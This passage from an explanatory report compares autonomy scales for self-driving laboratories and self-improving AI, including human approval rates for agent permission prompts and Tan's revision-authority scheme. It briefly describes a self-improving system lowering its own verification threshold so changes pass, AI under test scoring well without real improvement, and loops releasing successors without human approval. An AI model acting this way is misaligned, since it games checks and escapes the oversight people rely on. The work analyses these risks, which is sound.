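Even when people know that their job is to approve, they may do it badly. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but that figure alone proves little because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated check blocked the same commands in 89% of cases. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than engineers working on their own projects.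 But the decline over a session is a bad sign for any loop in which one person must approve hundreds of edits.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans. The check now does much of the approver's work, determining which actions go ahead. A scale based on user roles leaves out the check, because it requests nothing and so isn't a user in Feng's sense.

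Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented. A company that wants people to have real influence over a loop might therefore ask them to review each round's plan instead of every command. Anthropic did not test whether users would catch a dangerous plan.

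## What do the scales for self-driving laboratories add?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result helps the software choose the next one. This process is more like an AI improvement loop than driving is, because the laboratory searches through possibilities, tests them and selects the best. Some of the scales for these laboratories also grade who decides what the software may search through, which the driving levels leave out.

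*Autonomous Chemical Experiments* (Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory that made thin films for solar cells. Its software could vary the concentration of one additive from 0 to 100% and the heating time from 0 to 240 seconds. The system measured roughly how well each film carried electric charge, and an algorithm used the earlier results to propose the next pair of settings. Two separate runs each found the same best settings in under 30 hours. People had chosen the additive, the ranges and the measurement, and the software chose the settings for every film.

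### From driving levels to closed loops

*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) adapts the driving levels to laboratories that engineer organisms, with the researcher as the driver and the equipment as the vehicle. At Level 0, people do essentially all the work. At Level 1, machines help with single tasks, such as pipetting. At Level 2, they also fill in the details of a plan or check for likely problems.

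The main transition comes at Level 3, where the machine runs several cycles of designing, building and testing by itself and involves people only when something unusual happens or a batch ends. It must also learn at least enough from each cycle not to propose a failed design again. A Level 4 system does all the laboratory procedures and routine analysis, while a person interprets the results and adjusts the plans. At Level 5 the person only sets goals and receives results.

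Level 3 does not require advanced AI. In *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) treat Level 3 as the minimum for a self-driving laboratory and find that a system from 1988 met it. That system improved chemical yields by adjusting the quantity of one reagent or the reaction time.

The autonomy level also leaves out most of the human work done in advance. Beal and Rogers point out that the most autonomous demonstrations needed a great deal of it, and compare these demonstrations to cars on a closed test course. They treat the range of work a system can handle as a separate axis from its autonomy level.

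*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) grades chemistry and materials laboratories by where people have to step in. In a piecewise system, a person transfers data from the equipment to the algorithm and then runs the experiment the algorithm selects. In a semi-closed-loop system, the equipment and the algorithm communicate directly, but a person still has to take measurements or reset part of the system between experiments. A closed-loop system does all of this without a person. A self-motivated system would also set its own scientific objectives, but no platform had done so when the paper was written.

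They also ask laboratories to report how long a system has run without help. One of their own reactors could run for a month, but somebody had to prepare a fresh chemical every two days, so its unassisted lifetime was two days. The same figure would be useful for an improvement loop, because a loop reported to have run for two weeks may have needed an engineer to restart it every morning.

### Separate grades for hardware and software

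*Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (Tom and colleagues, 2024) splits the grade in two. As Tobias and Wahab describe it, the hardware axis runs from manual experiments (0) through single automated tasks (1) and automated workflows (2) to a laboratory that needs people only for restocking, resetting and maintenance (3). The software axis depends on who sets the search space and who picks each experiment:

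| Software level | Search space | Choice of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People |
| 1 | People | Computer, for one cycle |
| 2 | People | Computer, over repeated cycles |
| 3 | Computer | Computer |

The two grades combine into an overall level. Level 4 requires at least a 2 on both axes, and Level 5 requires a 3 on both.

Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, deliberately grade laboratories on a single axis, and a laboratory must meet a minimum in each of five categories to reach a level. They place a battery-testing project at Level 2 even though software analyzed and interpreted all the data and made all the decisions about the tests. People still had to load the batteries, start and stop the cycling and decide when the experiment was complete. Two separate grades would have shown that the project's software was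 advanced but that it still relied on people for physical work. Tobias and Wahab prefer separate grades, and consider software more important for scientific progress because laboratory robots almost never do anything that a human worker couldn't.

### What people still have to supply

Takahashi, in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* (2024), defines seven levels by what people must give the machine before it can work.

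| Level | What people supply | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A program | Calculates | Simulation |
| 1 | Search space and scoring function | Searches a closed system, inside the computer | Playing Go |
| 2 | Search range and scoring function | Searches an open system by running experiments | A robot seeking better photocatalysts |
| 3 | The form of the hypotheses, a way to generate the first ones, and a measure of information gained | Proposes hypotheses of that form and tests them | A robot improving a model of yeast |
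| 4 | The subject and a measure of information gained | Also searches over the form of the hypotheses | Sakana AI's automated machine-learning researcher |
| 5 | The purpose of the research | Plans the research and decides what information is worth having | None |
| 6 | Nothing | Chooses its own purpose | None |

Takahashi uses the discovery of Neptune to explain Level 4. Astronomers accounted for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by adding an unknown planet to their model of the solar system. A Level 3 system whose model allowed only the known planets could have adjusted their orbits but not added another planet.

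The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, proposes research ideas, writes and runs the code to test them, and drafts a paper. Takahashi puts it at Level 4 only within machine-learning research, where a hypothesis is often just a proposal for raising a well-defined score. Such a hypothesis can be stated in ordinary language and tested by running a program. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose variants also begin as plain-language requests, would qualify for similar reasons.

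However, free-form proposals are not necessarily original. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the insights from The AI Scientist as largely incremental and closely tied to the code it started with.

### The scales of 2026

King's own scale has six levels. At Level 0, AI is an ordinary computing tool. At Level 1, it performs one bounded task. At Level 2, it links several tasks, but people repeatedly select, approve or pass on information. Level 3 is the closed loop, in which the system chooses and runs experiments "within a predefined question and experimental space". At Level 4, it formulates its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people define. At Level 5, it identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods.

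King wants autonomy reported separately from qualities such as capability, reliability, scientific importance and risk. The scale in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) combines autonomy with capability. A system must surpass human researchers to reach the top level, so a fully independent but mediocre system could not reach it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, grade chemistry agents by the outermost feedback loop they can close without a mandatory human decision:

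L = 1 + C(comp) + C(phys) + C(sci)

Each C is either 1 or 0. C(comp) is 1 if the agent uses digital evidence to revise something important, such as a candidate molecule or a plan. C(phys) is 1 if it also designs or adapts a physical experiment, runs it and responds to what happens. C(sci) is 1 if it also chooses and pursues new scientific questions. Each loop requires the one before it, so there are only four possible combinations, which are levels L1 to L4.

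Only human decisions that the ordinary workflow has to wait for count against an agent's level, so monitoring, emergency stops and limits that people set at the start do not. AutoLabs, which writes protocols for laboratory robots, is at L2 because a person must verify each protocol before it runs. Li and colleagues found no system at L4. They also propose reporting the share of important decisions that need a human, because agents at the same level can differ widely in that share.

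Within a stated domain, an agent's overall level is the highest one it reaches in at least a chosen share of its attempts. This makes the grade depend on capability again, as does the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed. An agent that failed too often would drop to a lower level even if its permissions stayed the same.

### Fixed search spaces and given questions

These scales show that people can limit a loop's freedom by fixing the search space it works in and by choosing the question it answers. The scales differ in whether they mark the removal of each limit and, if so, at which level.

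| Scale | The system can change its search space | The system can choose its question |
|---|---|---|
| Beal and Rogers | Not marked | Not marked; people set the goals even at Level 5 |
| Volk and Abolhasani | Not marked; they report the range of settings separately | Self-motivated |
| Tom and colleagues | Software level 3 | Not marked |
| Takahashi | Level 4, for the form of hypotheses | Level 6 |
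| King | Partly at Level 4, fully at Level 5 | Partly at Level 4, fully at Level 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Not marked | L4 |

King's scale relaxes the limits on the search space and the question together, so a system that could redraw its search space but had to answer a fixed question would have no obvious level. Takahashi's scale relaxes the limit on the search space first and the limit on the question later.

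Because of these differences, the same machine can be graded at different levels. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find better photocatalysts for producing hydrogen. It is at Level 2 on Takahashi's scale, because people supplied the search range and the score, and at Level 3 on Beal and Rogers's, because it closed the loop. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* lists it at the fourth of five levels. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders, is at Level 4 on Tobias and Wahab's scale. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places it at Level 5 and emphasizes that its loop ran without human supervision. A-Lab still received its list of target materials from outside.

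In current laboratories, humans mostly control the search space. According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), self-driving laboratories still depend on controlled search spaces. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that selects measurements within researcher-approved limits, which the agent may not change. Separate laboratory software checks every request against these limits, so enforcing them does not depend on the agent.

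Many researchers also want to choose the research question themselves. In a survey of materials researchers by Hung and colleagues, only 26% were comfortable with automating their full workflow. Others wanted people to keep tasks such as generating ideas and defining objectives. The survey is from 2023, and its 102 respondents were recruited by email and social media, so it is weak evidence about scientists in general and even weaker evidence about AI researchers.

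### From five reaction parameters to five training settings

Tobias and Wahab summarize a 2022 project that searched for better conditions for the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common carbon-bonding reaction. The project considered 11 pairs of starting materials, 7 catalysts, 3 solvents, 2 bases and 2 temperatures, which gave 924 possible combinations. A machine-learning model learned from an initial set of experiments to predict yields, and the project found conditions that worked substantially better than a widely used standard. People still dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products.

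Because of this manual work, the project was at best semi-closed-loop on Volk and Abolhasani's scale and at about Level 2 on King's. It also fits Level 2 on Takahashi's scale, but there the reason is that people supplied the search range and the score.

Now suppose the same kind of software searches for a good way to train a small language model. It can choose from 11 datasets, 7 optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), 3 batch sizes (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment), 2 schedules for the size of the adjustments, and 2 model sizes. There are again 924 combinations, and a test score replaces the yield. A script starts each training run, reads the score and passes it to the search algorithm.

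This search is closed-loop from the start, although the software controls no more of the research than it did in the chemistry project. The higher grade comes entirely from removing the pipetting and manual analysis. Machine-learning engineers have run such searches, known as hyperparameter optimisation, for years. A claim that an AI company has "closed the loop" could therefore describe this routine practice.

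It isn't clear which of King's levels applies to training runs. One of his examples of a Level 1 task is optimising a specified function, while Level 3 involves choosing and running experiments. A training run is both a calculation and an experiment, whereas a chemist can easily tell the two apart. Takahashi's levels have a similar problem. The search stays inside a computer, as at Level 1, but he also describes open systems as ones where getting a score is slow, costly or uncertain, which would put expensive training runs at Level 2.

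The software would gain real freedom if it could change the search space by writing an eighth optimiser or adding a setting that nobody had listed. If it could decide that the model should get better at translation instead of arithmetic, it would be choosing the question, and it could have either ability without the other.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place because its search space includes almost any Python program, and the software axis does not distinguish a space that large from a short menu. People fixed this search space too, so the system belongs at level 2 on that axis, alongside the search over 924 combinations.

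### What doesn't transfer

When the experiments are programs, the hardware axis hardly distinguishes one improvement loop from another, because nearly all of them would get a 3. People still replace failed machines in a data centre, but this wouldn't lower the grade, since even a top-rated automated laboratory relies on people for maintenance. The software grade would therefore determine the overall level. A loop that set its own search space would reach Level 5, even if people had chosen its objective and written all its tests.

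The levels for molecular agents produce the opposite result. Because C(sci) requires C(phys), an agent that never runs a physical experiment cannot rise above L2. A software loop that chose its own research questions and ran unattended for months would get the same grade as one that repaired its own simulations. Li and colleagues designed the levels for chemistry, where a computed prediction still needs a laboratory test, whereas a coding agent can test its work by running the code.

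Laboratory scales also assume that the researcher and the object of study are separate. A better photocatalyst does not make the robot better at choosing its next experiment, but an improved coding agent may write its own next version. King notes another advantage of studying nature: it does not try to deceive the scientist. An AI system under test, however, may find ways to score well without getting better at the intended task.

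A few scales include an AI researcher that changes itself, but only at their top level. Takahashi mentions self-improvement at Level 6, where the AI also chooses its own purpose. *Position* (2025), a proposal for "intelligent science laboratories", reserves "self-evolution" for the highest of its four levels. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not fit this ordering, because it rewrote its own code while people kept control of its objective.

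## How do the ladders written for self-improving AI define their levels?

Several ladders published in 2026 grade the improvement process, which most laboratory scales leave out or mention only at the top. They differ in what increases from one level to the next. On some, AI makes more of the decisions. On others, the change reaches a deeper part of the system, the gains spread to more tasks, or the evidence becomes stronger.

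### Who decides what to improve

Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 Chinese researchers, proposed five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, posted in September 2026. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, they were interested in self-improvement partly as a way to deal with the rising cost of developing AI models. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes what the AI takes over at each level. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

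| Level | What the AI takes over | Example for a coding model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | Engineers order extra training on database code, and the AI prepares the data and runs the training |
| 2 | Diagnosing weaknesses and deciding how to fix them | The AI notices that its changes often break older code and gives itself a testing tool |
| 3 | Deciding what to learn next | The AI decides to practise on very large codebases and collects the exercises |
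| 4 | Deciding how to adapt after deployment | The AI chooses which lessons to keep from its work for customers |
| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process | The AI replaces its method for finding weaknesses, and later versions use the new method |

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) assigns higher levels to systems that control more decisions. The areas of control are execution, strategy, experience, adaptation in deployment, and the improvement mechanisms that later versions inherit. The difference between strategy and experience is easy to miss. A student at Level 2 would work out why they kept failing an exercise that a teacher had set, while a student at Level 3 would also choose the exercises.

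*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Level 5 autonomy as an agent selecting persistent changes to a mechanism that governs later revisions, so trying a new method once doesn't qualify. The new mechanism doesn't have to be better than the old one, since Duan and colleagues treat proving that successors are better as a separate matter.

At Level 5, according to The Rundown AI, people may still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. Control over resources would let them stop the loop by withholding computing power. People with all these powers would have a much larger role than they do at the top of Takahashi's scale for laboratories, where the AI chooses its own purpose.

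Level 5 allows people to keep these powers but doesn't require it. A loop that released its own successors without human approval would also be at Level 5, so an outsider who knows only the level can't tell whether anyone can block a release.

The order of the levels is also debatable. A research agent that never leaves its sandbox has no customers to learn from, so it cannot do what Level 4 describes, but it could still redesign its own improvement process, which is the top level. Hyperagents, a small research project, can already do this.

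### What changes and how far the gain reaches

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that robots increasingly perform tasks by themselves, but people still collect their training data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and decide which updates to adopt. The robots lack what Zhou and colleagues call "improvement autonomy".

Their ladder divides a robot into two parts. The task-execution system consists of the models and harness that the robot uses to do its tasks, and the improvement procedure produces and judges changes. Four of the six levels come from crossing the part that changes with the reach of the gain:

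| | Gain on the same task | Gain across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task-execution system changes | L1 | L3 |
| The improvement procedure changes too | L2 | L4 |

L0 systems keep no changes of their own, and an L4 system reaches L5 when there is proof that its revised procedures produce better improvements.

Turning this grid into a single line can, oddly, place one robot at L3 and another at L2 even though people fixed more of the first robot's improvement process. A robot that revises its own training method but gets better at only one task is at L2, while a robot whose training method never changes is at L3 if its new skills carry over to other tasks.

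The grid also depends on what counts as a different task. Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it requires. Picking up a cup from a table and picking one up from the top of a cabinet are the same task, because only the position of the cup differs. Taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot has to open the door first. Using familiar skills in a new order also makes a new task. A change retained from the original tasks counts as a gain across tasks only if the robot uses it in the new tasks and it contributes to the robot's performance there.

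This works reasonably well for robots, whose skills have familiar names such as grasping, pouring and opening. It would be harder to apply to a coding agent, because nobody has an agreed list of coding skills. For example, fixing a bug in a web framework might or might not require the same skills as fixing one in a plotting library.

### Why human help means L0

A robot that adjusts its grip halfway through a task is still at L0, because the adjustment ends with the task. Zhou and colleagues also put a loop at L0 if the changes it keeps depend on people intervening or labelling during improvement, so that only autonomous improvement counts toward the higher levels.

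This rule gives very different systems the same grade. L0 includes both a robot that never learns and one that rewrites its own training method while a technician labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The second robot is graded L0 whether the technician spends five minutes a day on this or is responsible for most of the progress.

Above L0, the robot ladder no longer measures the human role. Nobody intervenes at any level from L1 to L4, so those levels differ only in the kind of change and its reach. Duan and colleagues' levels instead track who makes which decisions, and people remain involved to some degree throughout. A loop that redesigned its own improvement process but depended on a technician's labels might be at Level 5 on their ladder and at L0 on the robot ladder.

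People keep a background role at every level of the robot ladder. They build the first version of the robot and its improvement procedure, and Zhou and colleagues specify that the robot cannot change the safety rules.

### Generations and the outside evaluator

The formal version of the ladder treats an improving robot as a series of generations. A generation is everything the robot retains after a given number of rounds, which Zhou and colleagues write as:

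Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

Here k is the number of rounds so far, Θ is the weights of the robot's models, H is its harness, Φ is its improvement procedure, and D is its stored records of past tasks and updates. One part of the improvement procedure edits the harness, another trains the models, and the third, a verification part called Ver, selects which changes to keep.

In the next round, the robot performs tasks and adds the results to its records. Then it applies the improvement procedure:

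(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

The current procedure takes the current weights and harness, along with itself, reads the updated records, and produces the next version of all three. It can therefore rewrite itself, and the rewritten version runs the next round.

Routine updating doesn't count as a change to the procedure. For example, many robots use a learned classifier to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and their training code keeps refitting that classifier to new data by the same method. Switching from imitating successful examples to learning by trial and error would count, provided the robot kept the new method for later rounds.

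The robot can also change Ver, which is a problem. Suppose Ver accepts a new way of gripping only if it succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, and the robot lowers the requirement to 12. More changes will pass, but the robot may not improve.

Zhou and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator, E, which is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. E is used to evaluate every change to Ver. It is also used to score the robot after each update, which indirectly tests the improvement procedure. As the robot learns to do more, someone outside the system has to add new tasks to E. Scores from before and after tasks are added aren't comparable, so testers must either retest the older generations or compare all generations on a fixed subset of tasks.

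A hidden evaluator needs less human effort per round than the audits Tan proposed, but it can catch only the failures that its tasks and scoring rule reveal.

L5 requires testers to compare the old and new improvement procedures using the same starting generation, experience and budget. If the robot begins with a 50% success rate, and the old procedure raises it to 58% while the new one raises it to 63%, the revision helped. Gains of 8 points in one round and 10 in the next wouldn't be enough to show this, because the later round also had more experience to draw on.

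In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues describe L5 more strictly than in their formal definition, as each update yielding a larger gain than the one before. The formal definition is more sensible. A robot that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 more percentage points, so its gains could shrink even while its improvement procedure kept winning fair comparisons. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) has since turned the upper levels into tests for a robot agent in simulation.

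### Moving the robot ladder to software

Two parts of this ladder need adjusting before anyone can apply it to ordinary software. One is the requirement that improvements depend on physical evidence, from the real world or a physics simulator. A coding agent has no such evidence, so anyone grading it has to drop the requirement.

The other is the rule for sorting components. Zhou and colleagues assign a component to the task-execution system if the robot uses it to carry out tasks, and to the improvement procedure if its only use is to produce or judge retained changes. In a robot, the code that controls the gripper is usually separate from the code that trains the models.

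In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, an agent uses the same editing tools to fix bugs in SWE-bench tasks and to write the next agent. The rule assigns those tools to the task-execution system, so the loop appears to change only its ability to do tasks, even though a better editing tool may also help it write better successors. The ladder's central distinction hides this overlap, which is the main reason people find self-editing agents interesting.

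### Earlier and shorter ladders

The distinction between improving a system and improving its ability to improve is older than language models. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) has three levels.

The first level is modification, in which a program changes its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. The next is weak self-improvement, in which software optimises itself or adapts to its users. The strongest is recursive improvement, the only level at which a system can replace its whole approach with a different one, and can do so many times.

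An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs more efficient, shows why repetition alone isn't recursive improvement. Yampolskiy suggests that running it on its own code might make it 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second. After a few more rounds the gains stop. The compiler has improved itself several times without finding a new way to improve. The levels on this ladder rise with the power of self-modification, and none depends on whether a person is involved.

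*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) has a similar ladder for AI agents, running from L0 to L3:

- At L0, the agent follows a workflow that was fixed before the task began.
- At L1, it can revise the workflow during a task in response to feedback.
- At L2, a fixed updater uses past experience to change the agent's model or harness.
- At L3, the updater changes as well, and the revised updater produces the next version of the agent.

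Even at L3, the procedure that revises the updater may be fixed, or it may revise itself. Human demonstrations, annotations and outside evaluations can provide extra supervision. On the robot ladder, a loop that depended on such annotations would drop to L0.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also uses L0 to L3, but its levels grade evidence for a particular claim. L0 is adaptation within one task, L1 is a lasting gain in capability, L2 is a revised improvement process that later rounds inherit, and L3 is verified evidence that the revised process is better at improving the system than the old one. The review treats the strength of the evidence and the autonomy levels of Duan and colleagues as different aspects of improvement.

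On a ladder of evidence, a claim can move up without any change to the loop. Suppose a company's agent has been rewriting its own improvement procedure for six months, and the claim starts at L2. If researchers then run a careful comparison and the new procedure does better, the claim moves to L3, even though the agent and the people supervising it are working as they did before. The step from L4 to L5 on the robot ladder works the same way.

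*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) puts what is being improved and who drives the improvement on separate axes. It sets out seven milestones: refining outputs, training foundation models, evolving the harness, generating environments to learn in, automating feedback, evolving agents and environments together, and finally recursive self-improvement. The list gives engineers a more concrete idea of the work than a number does, but systems can reach the milestones in a different order. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its harness, the third milestone, without training a model, the second.

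### Ladders for a company, a product and a regulator

The ladders above are mostly for classifying research. Other groups have written scales to describe their own work or to decide which rules should apply to it.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report from Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers who built it directed many AI agents, which processed data, ran experiments, monitored the computing cluster and helped with deployment. Nine core contributors then used a five-level rubric to assess how autonomous the agents had been.

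The rubric grades each kind of work separately, so designing the model's architecture can get a lower grade than monitoring its training. Grades rise as agents depend less on human judgement and direction. Agents could get a high grade without improving themselves, by doing all this work on somebody else's model. An improvement loop with the same people in charge could get the same grades, so the rubric wouldn't distinguish it from ordinary automation.

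*ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a commercial system for industries such as aerospace and drug manufacturing, along with an autonomy framework with levels A1 to A6. To improve itself, the system repeatedly generates possible changes, predicts their effects, tests their safety and gradually applies the approved ones. Another component learns which types of change tend to succeed, so part of the improvement procedure also improves.

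Dobrin and Chmiel, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company that makes ARYA, combine the autonomy levels with an "Unfireable Safety Kernel". They say no part of the system, including the part that makes improvements, can switch off or bypass the kernel. The kernel is meant to keep the boundary where people put it as autonomy rises.

The kernel resembles the protected safety rules in the robot ladder. Specifying it is useful because two systems at A5 would be very different if only one could edit its own limits. But a system's level doesn't show that its kernel works. To find out, people would have to examine the code and try to break it.

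Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) describes a continuum. At one end, humans drive every step of AI development, as they traditionally have. At the other, an AI system could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. The company is now delegating a growing share of development work to AI, but it says that it has not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable.

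The share of delegated work rises with each level here, but a share can be misleading. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. That figure is compatible with several levels on the ladder of Duan and colleagues, because people could have specified what every line should do or left most of the design to Claude.

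The far end of Anthropic's continuum, where an AI develops its successor fully autonomously, also goes beyond Level 5 on that ladder. An AI that redesigned its own improvement process would qualify for Level 5 even if people still set its objectives and vetoed bad releases.

A commentary by the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, published as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), proposes five classes for regulation, each with its own rules:

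| Class | What the AI does | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed objective | Isolation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
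| 5 | Achieves full recursive self-improvement | In principle, a ban on unsupervised development |

Unclear boundaries between classes cause problems when the class number determines whether a company needs a licence. The Darwin Gödel Machine could be class 2, because it optimises towards a fixed objective, or class 3, because it also changes its own structure. Under these rules, the choice of class would determine whether the loop had to undergo outside tests.

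### What "level 3" means

Someone who reads that an AI system has reached "level 3" learns very little without the name of the ladder.

| Ladder | What rises | Meaning of level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The AI's control over its improvement | The AI decides what to learn next |
| Zhou and colleagues | The part that changes and the reach of the gain | The task-execution system improves itself across tasks, with a fixed improvement procedure |
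| *Vision in the Era of Agents* | The layer of the agent that changes | The updater itself changes |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | The strength of the evidence | Tests confirm that the revised procedure improves the system better |
| Huxiu commentary | The AI's part in research, and the restrictions on it | The AI proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure |
| Yampolskiy | The power of self-modification | Software improves its own ability to improve |

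Level 3 is the top level in three of these rows and an intermediate level in the other three. On the robot ladder, level 3 requires less than level 2 in one respect, because the improvement procedure can stay fixed.

The same loop can also get several level numbers. AIDE², built by the startup Weco, uses one AI agent to rewrite a research agent's code. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the loop ran for eight days and produced a better research agent than one that human engineers had spent two years tuning. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), the rewriting agent stayed fixed, and the loop accepted seven changes. The improvements carried over to four benchmarks that the developers had held back.

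This is L1 on the evidence ladder in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* because the research agent made a lasting gain, but the process that improved it didn't change.

It fits Level 2 best on the ladder of Duan and colleagues. The outer agent worked out its own changes to the code rather than only carrying out upgrades that people designed. The reported results don't suggest that it also chose what the research agent should learn.

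The loop is L3 on the robot ladder if the requirement for physical evidence is dropped, because a fixed procedure changed the task-execution system and the gains carried over to other benchmarks. This grade assumes that those benchmarks count as different tasks. If they required the same sequence of skills, the loop would be L1.

Published descriptions of AIDE² differ in a similar way. Weco claims Level 1 for it, not Levels 2 or 3, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) places it at L2, on a ladder where the evidence for L3 comes from models that edit their own weights. The levels differ even though these writers agree on what the loop did.

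The developers also tried using the evolved research agent to drive the outer loop. Over three runs, its final score was 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-designed driver, and they called the result inconclusive. If the evolved agent had clearly won under an independent evaluator, and the loop had adopted it as the new driver by itself, AIDE² could have risen from L1 to L3 on the evidence ladder, from Level 2 to Level 5 on the ladder of Duan and colleagues, and from L3 to L5 on the robot ladder. This could have happened with people still setting the same objective, tests and budget.

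## Who may change the system, as opposed to who runs it?

Tan's "autonomy as revision authority" scheme, published in July 2026, grades a system by which of its decisions an AI may change, regardless of who or what carries them out. The scheme covers ordinary software such as databases and caches, and it can also describe the formula that picked parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Occupying a decision and revising it

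Tan divides a system into decision points. Each has a set of options, the information available when choosing, and a criterion for judging the choice. The decider is whatever makes the choice, whether a person, a fixed rule, a learned model or an AI agent.

Suppose a news website keeps copies of some articles in a cache, a small, fast memory. When the cache is full and a reader requests an article that isn't in it, the site has to remove one to make room. The options for this decision are the articles in the cache. The information might be when readers last requested each one, and the criterion might be how many later requests the cache can serve.

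A decider "occupies" a decision point if it makes the choice there, and revision authority is permission to change the decider. If a neural network picks which article to remove and engineers retrain it whenever readers' habits change, the network occupies the decision, but the engineers hold the revision authority. Tan calls such a network "an expensive resident" and gives the system no autonomy grade for having it.

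In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a formula selected the parents, and Zhang and colleagues had the authority to revise it. Recording both facts avoids having to call selection simply "automatic" or "human".

### Levels of decision

One decision dominates another when its outcome determines the other's options, information or criterion. For example, the website's designers can affect the decision about which article to remove without settling it. If they start recording how often readers request each article, they add to the information available for that decision. If they decide that the slowest responses matter more than the average, they change its criterion.

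Tan uses this order to sort decisions into five levels:

| Level | Decision about the cache | Typical time to decide | Grade if an AI may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the website is for and whom it should serve quickly | Not given | None; people keep this |
| Design | Whether to have a cache, and what to record about each article | Months | Self-architecting |
| Implementation | Which program picks the article to remove | Days | Self-rewriting |
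| Policy | The settings of that program | Milliseconds to hours | Self-tuning |
| Runtime | Which article to remove now | Nanoseconds to milliseconds | None; there is nothing left to revise |

Starting with design, each level determines the choices available at the next. The design determines which programs would fit, the program determines which settings exist, and the settings determine which articles are removed. Removals happen constantly and each has little effect, while design decisions are rare and can affect the whole site. Tan numbers the levels from 0 for purpose to 4 for runtime, so a lower number means greater authority, the reverse of most autonomy scales.

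Tan argues that every decision inside the software belongs to exactly one of the lower four levels. A decision made while the software runs is a runtime decision. A decision made earlier is policy if engineers can revise it without changing code. It is implementation if revising it requires new code but can leave the interfaces, the objective and the invariants (conditions that no change may violate) as they are, and design otherwise.

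Companies seem to hand over authority in roughly this order. One car industry respondent interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described AI as having low authority over whole-system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over restructuring individual modules.

### The ladder

The three grades differ in how an AI could respond when conditions change. Suppose a search engine's crawler starts reading the website's entire archive and fills the cache with old articles that nobody will request again.

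A self-tuning system adjusts the removal program's settings, such as how long an article can stay without a new request. If no setting separates the crawler's requests from the readers', the cache keeps getting worse. Tan calls this saturation. The system can't recognize that it needs a different program, because deciding that is one level above its authority.

A self-rewriting system replaces the program, perhaps with one that first removes articles requested only once. The rest of the website doesn't need to change, because the new program receives the same information and returns the same kind of answer.

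A self-architecting system can redesign the website to label every request as coming from a reader or a crawler. This changes the interface between the cache and the rest of the site, so other teams may have to agree to it. Tan considers the self-architecting grade aspirational.

Each grade includes the authority of the grades below it, because a new program needs initial settings and a new design needs an initial program.

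Every grade also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the AI can make the revision, but a person or a schedule triggers it. If an engineer notices the slow cache and asks a coding agent for a new program, the system is weakly self-rewriting. In the strong form, the system detects that tuning no longer helps and starts the rewrite itself. Tan thinks most of the practical benefit comes from this step, because otherwise someone still has to watch for the problem.

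### Allocation and verification

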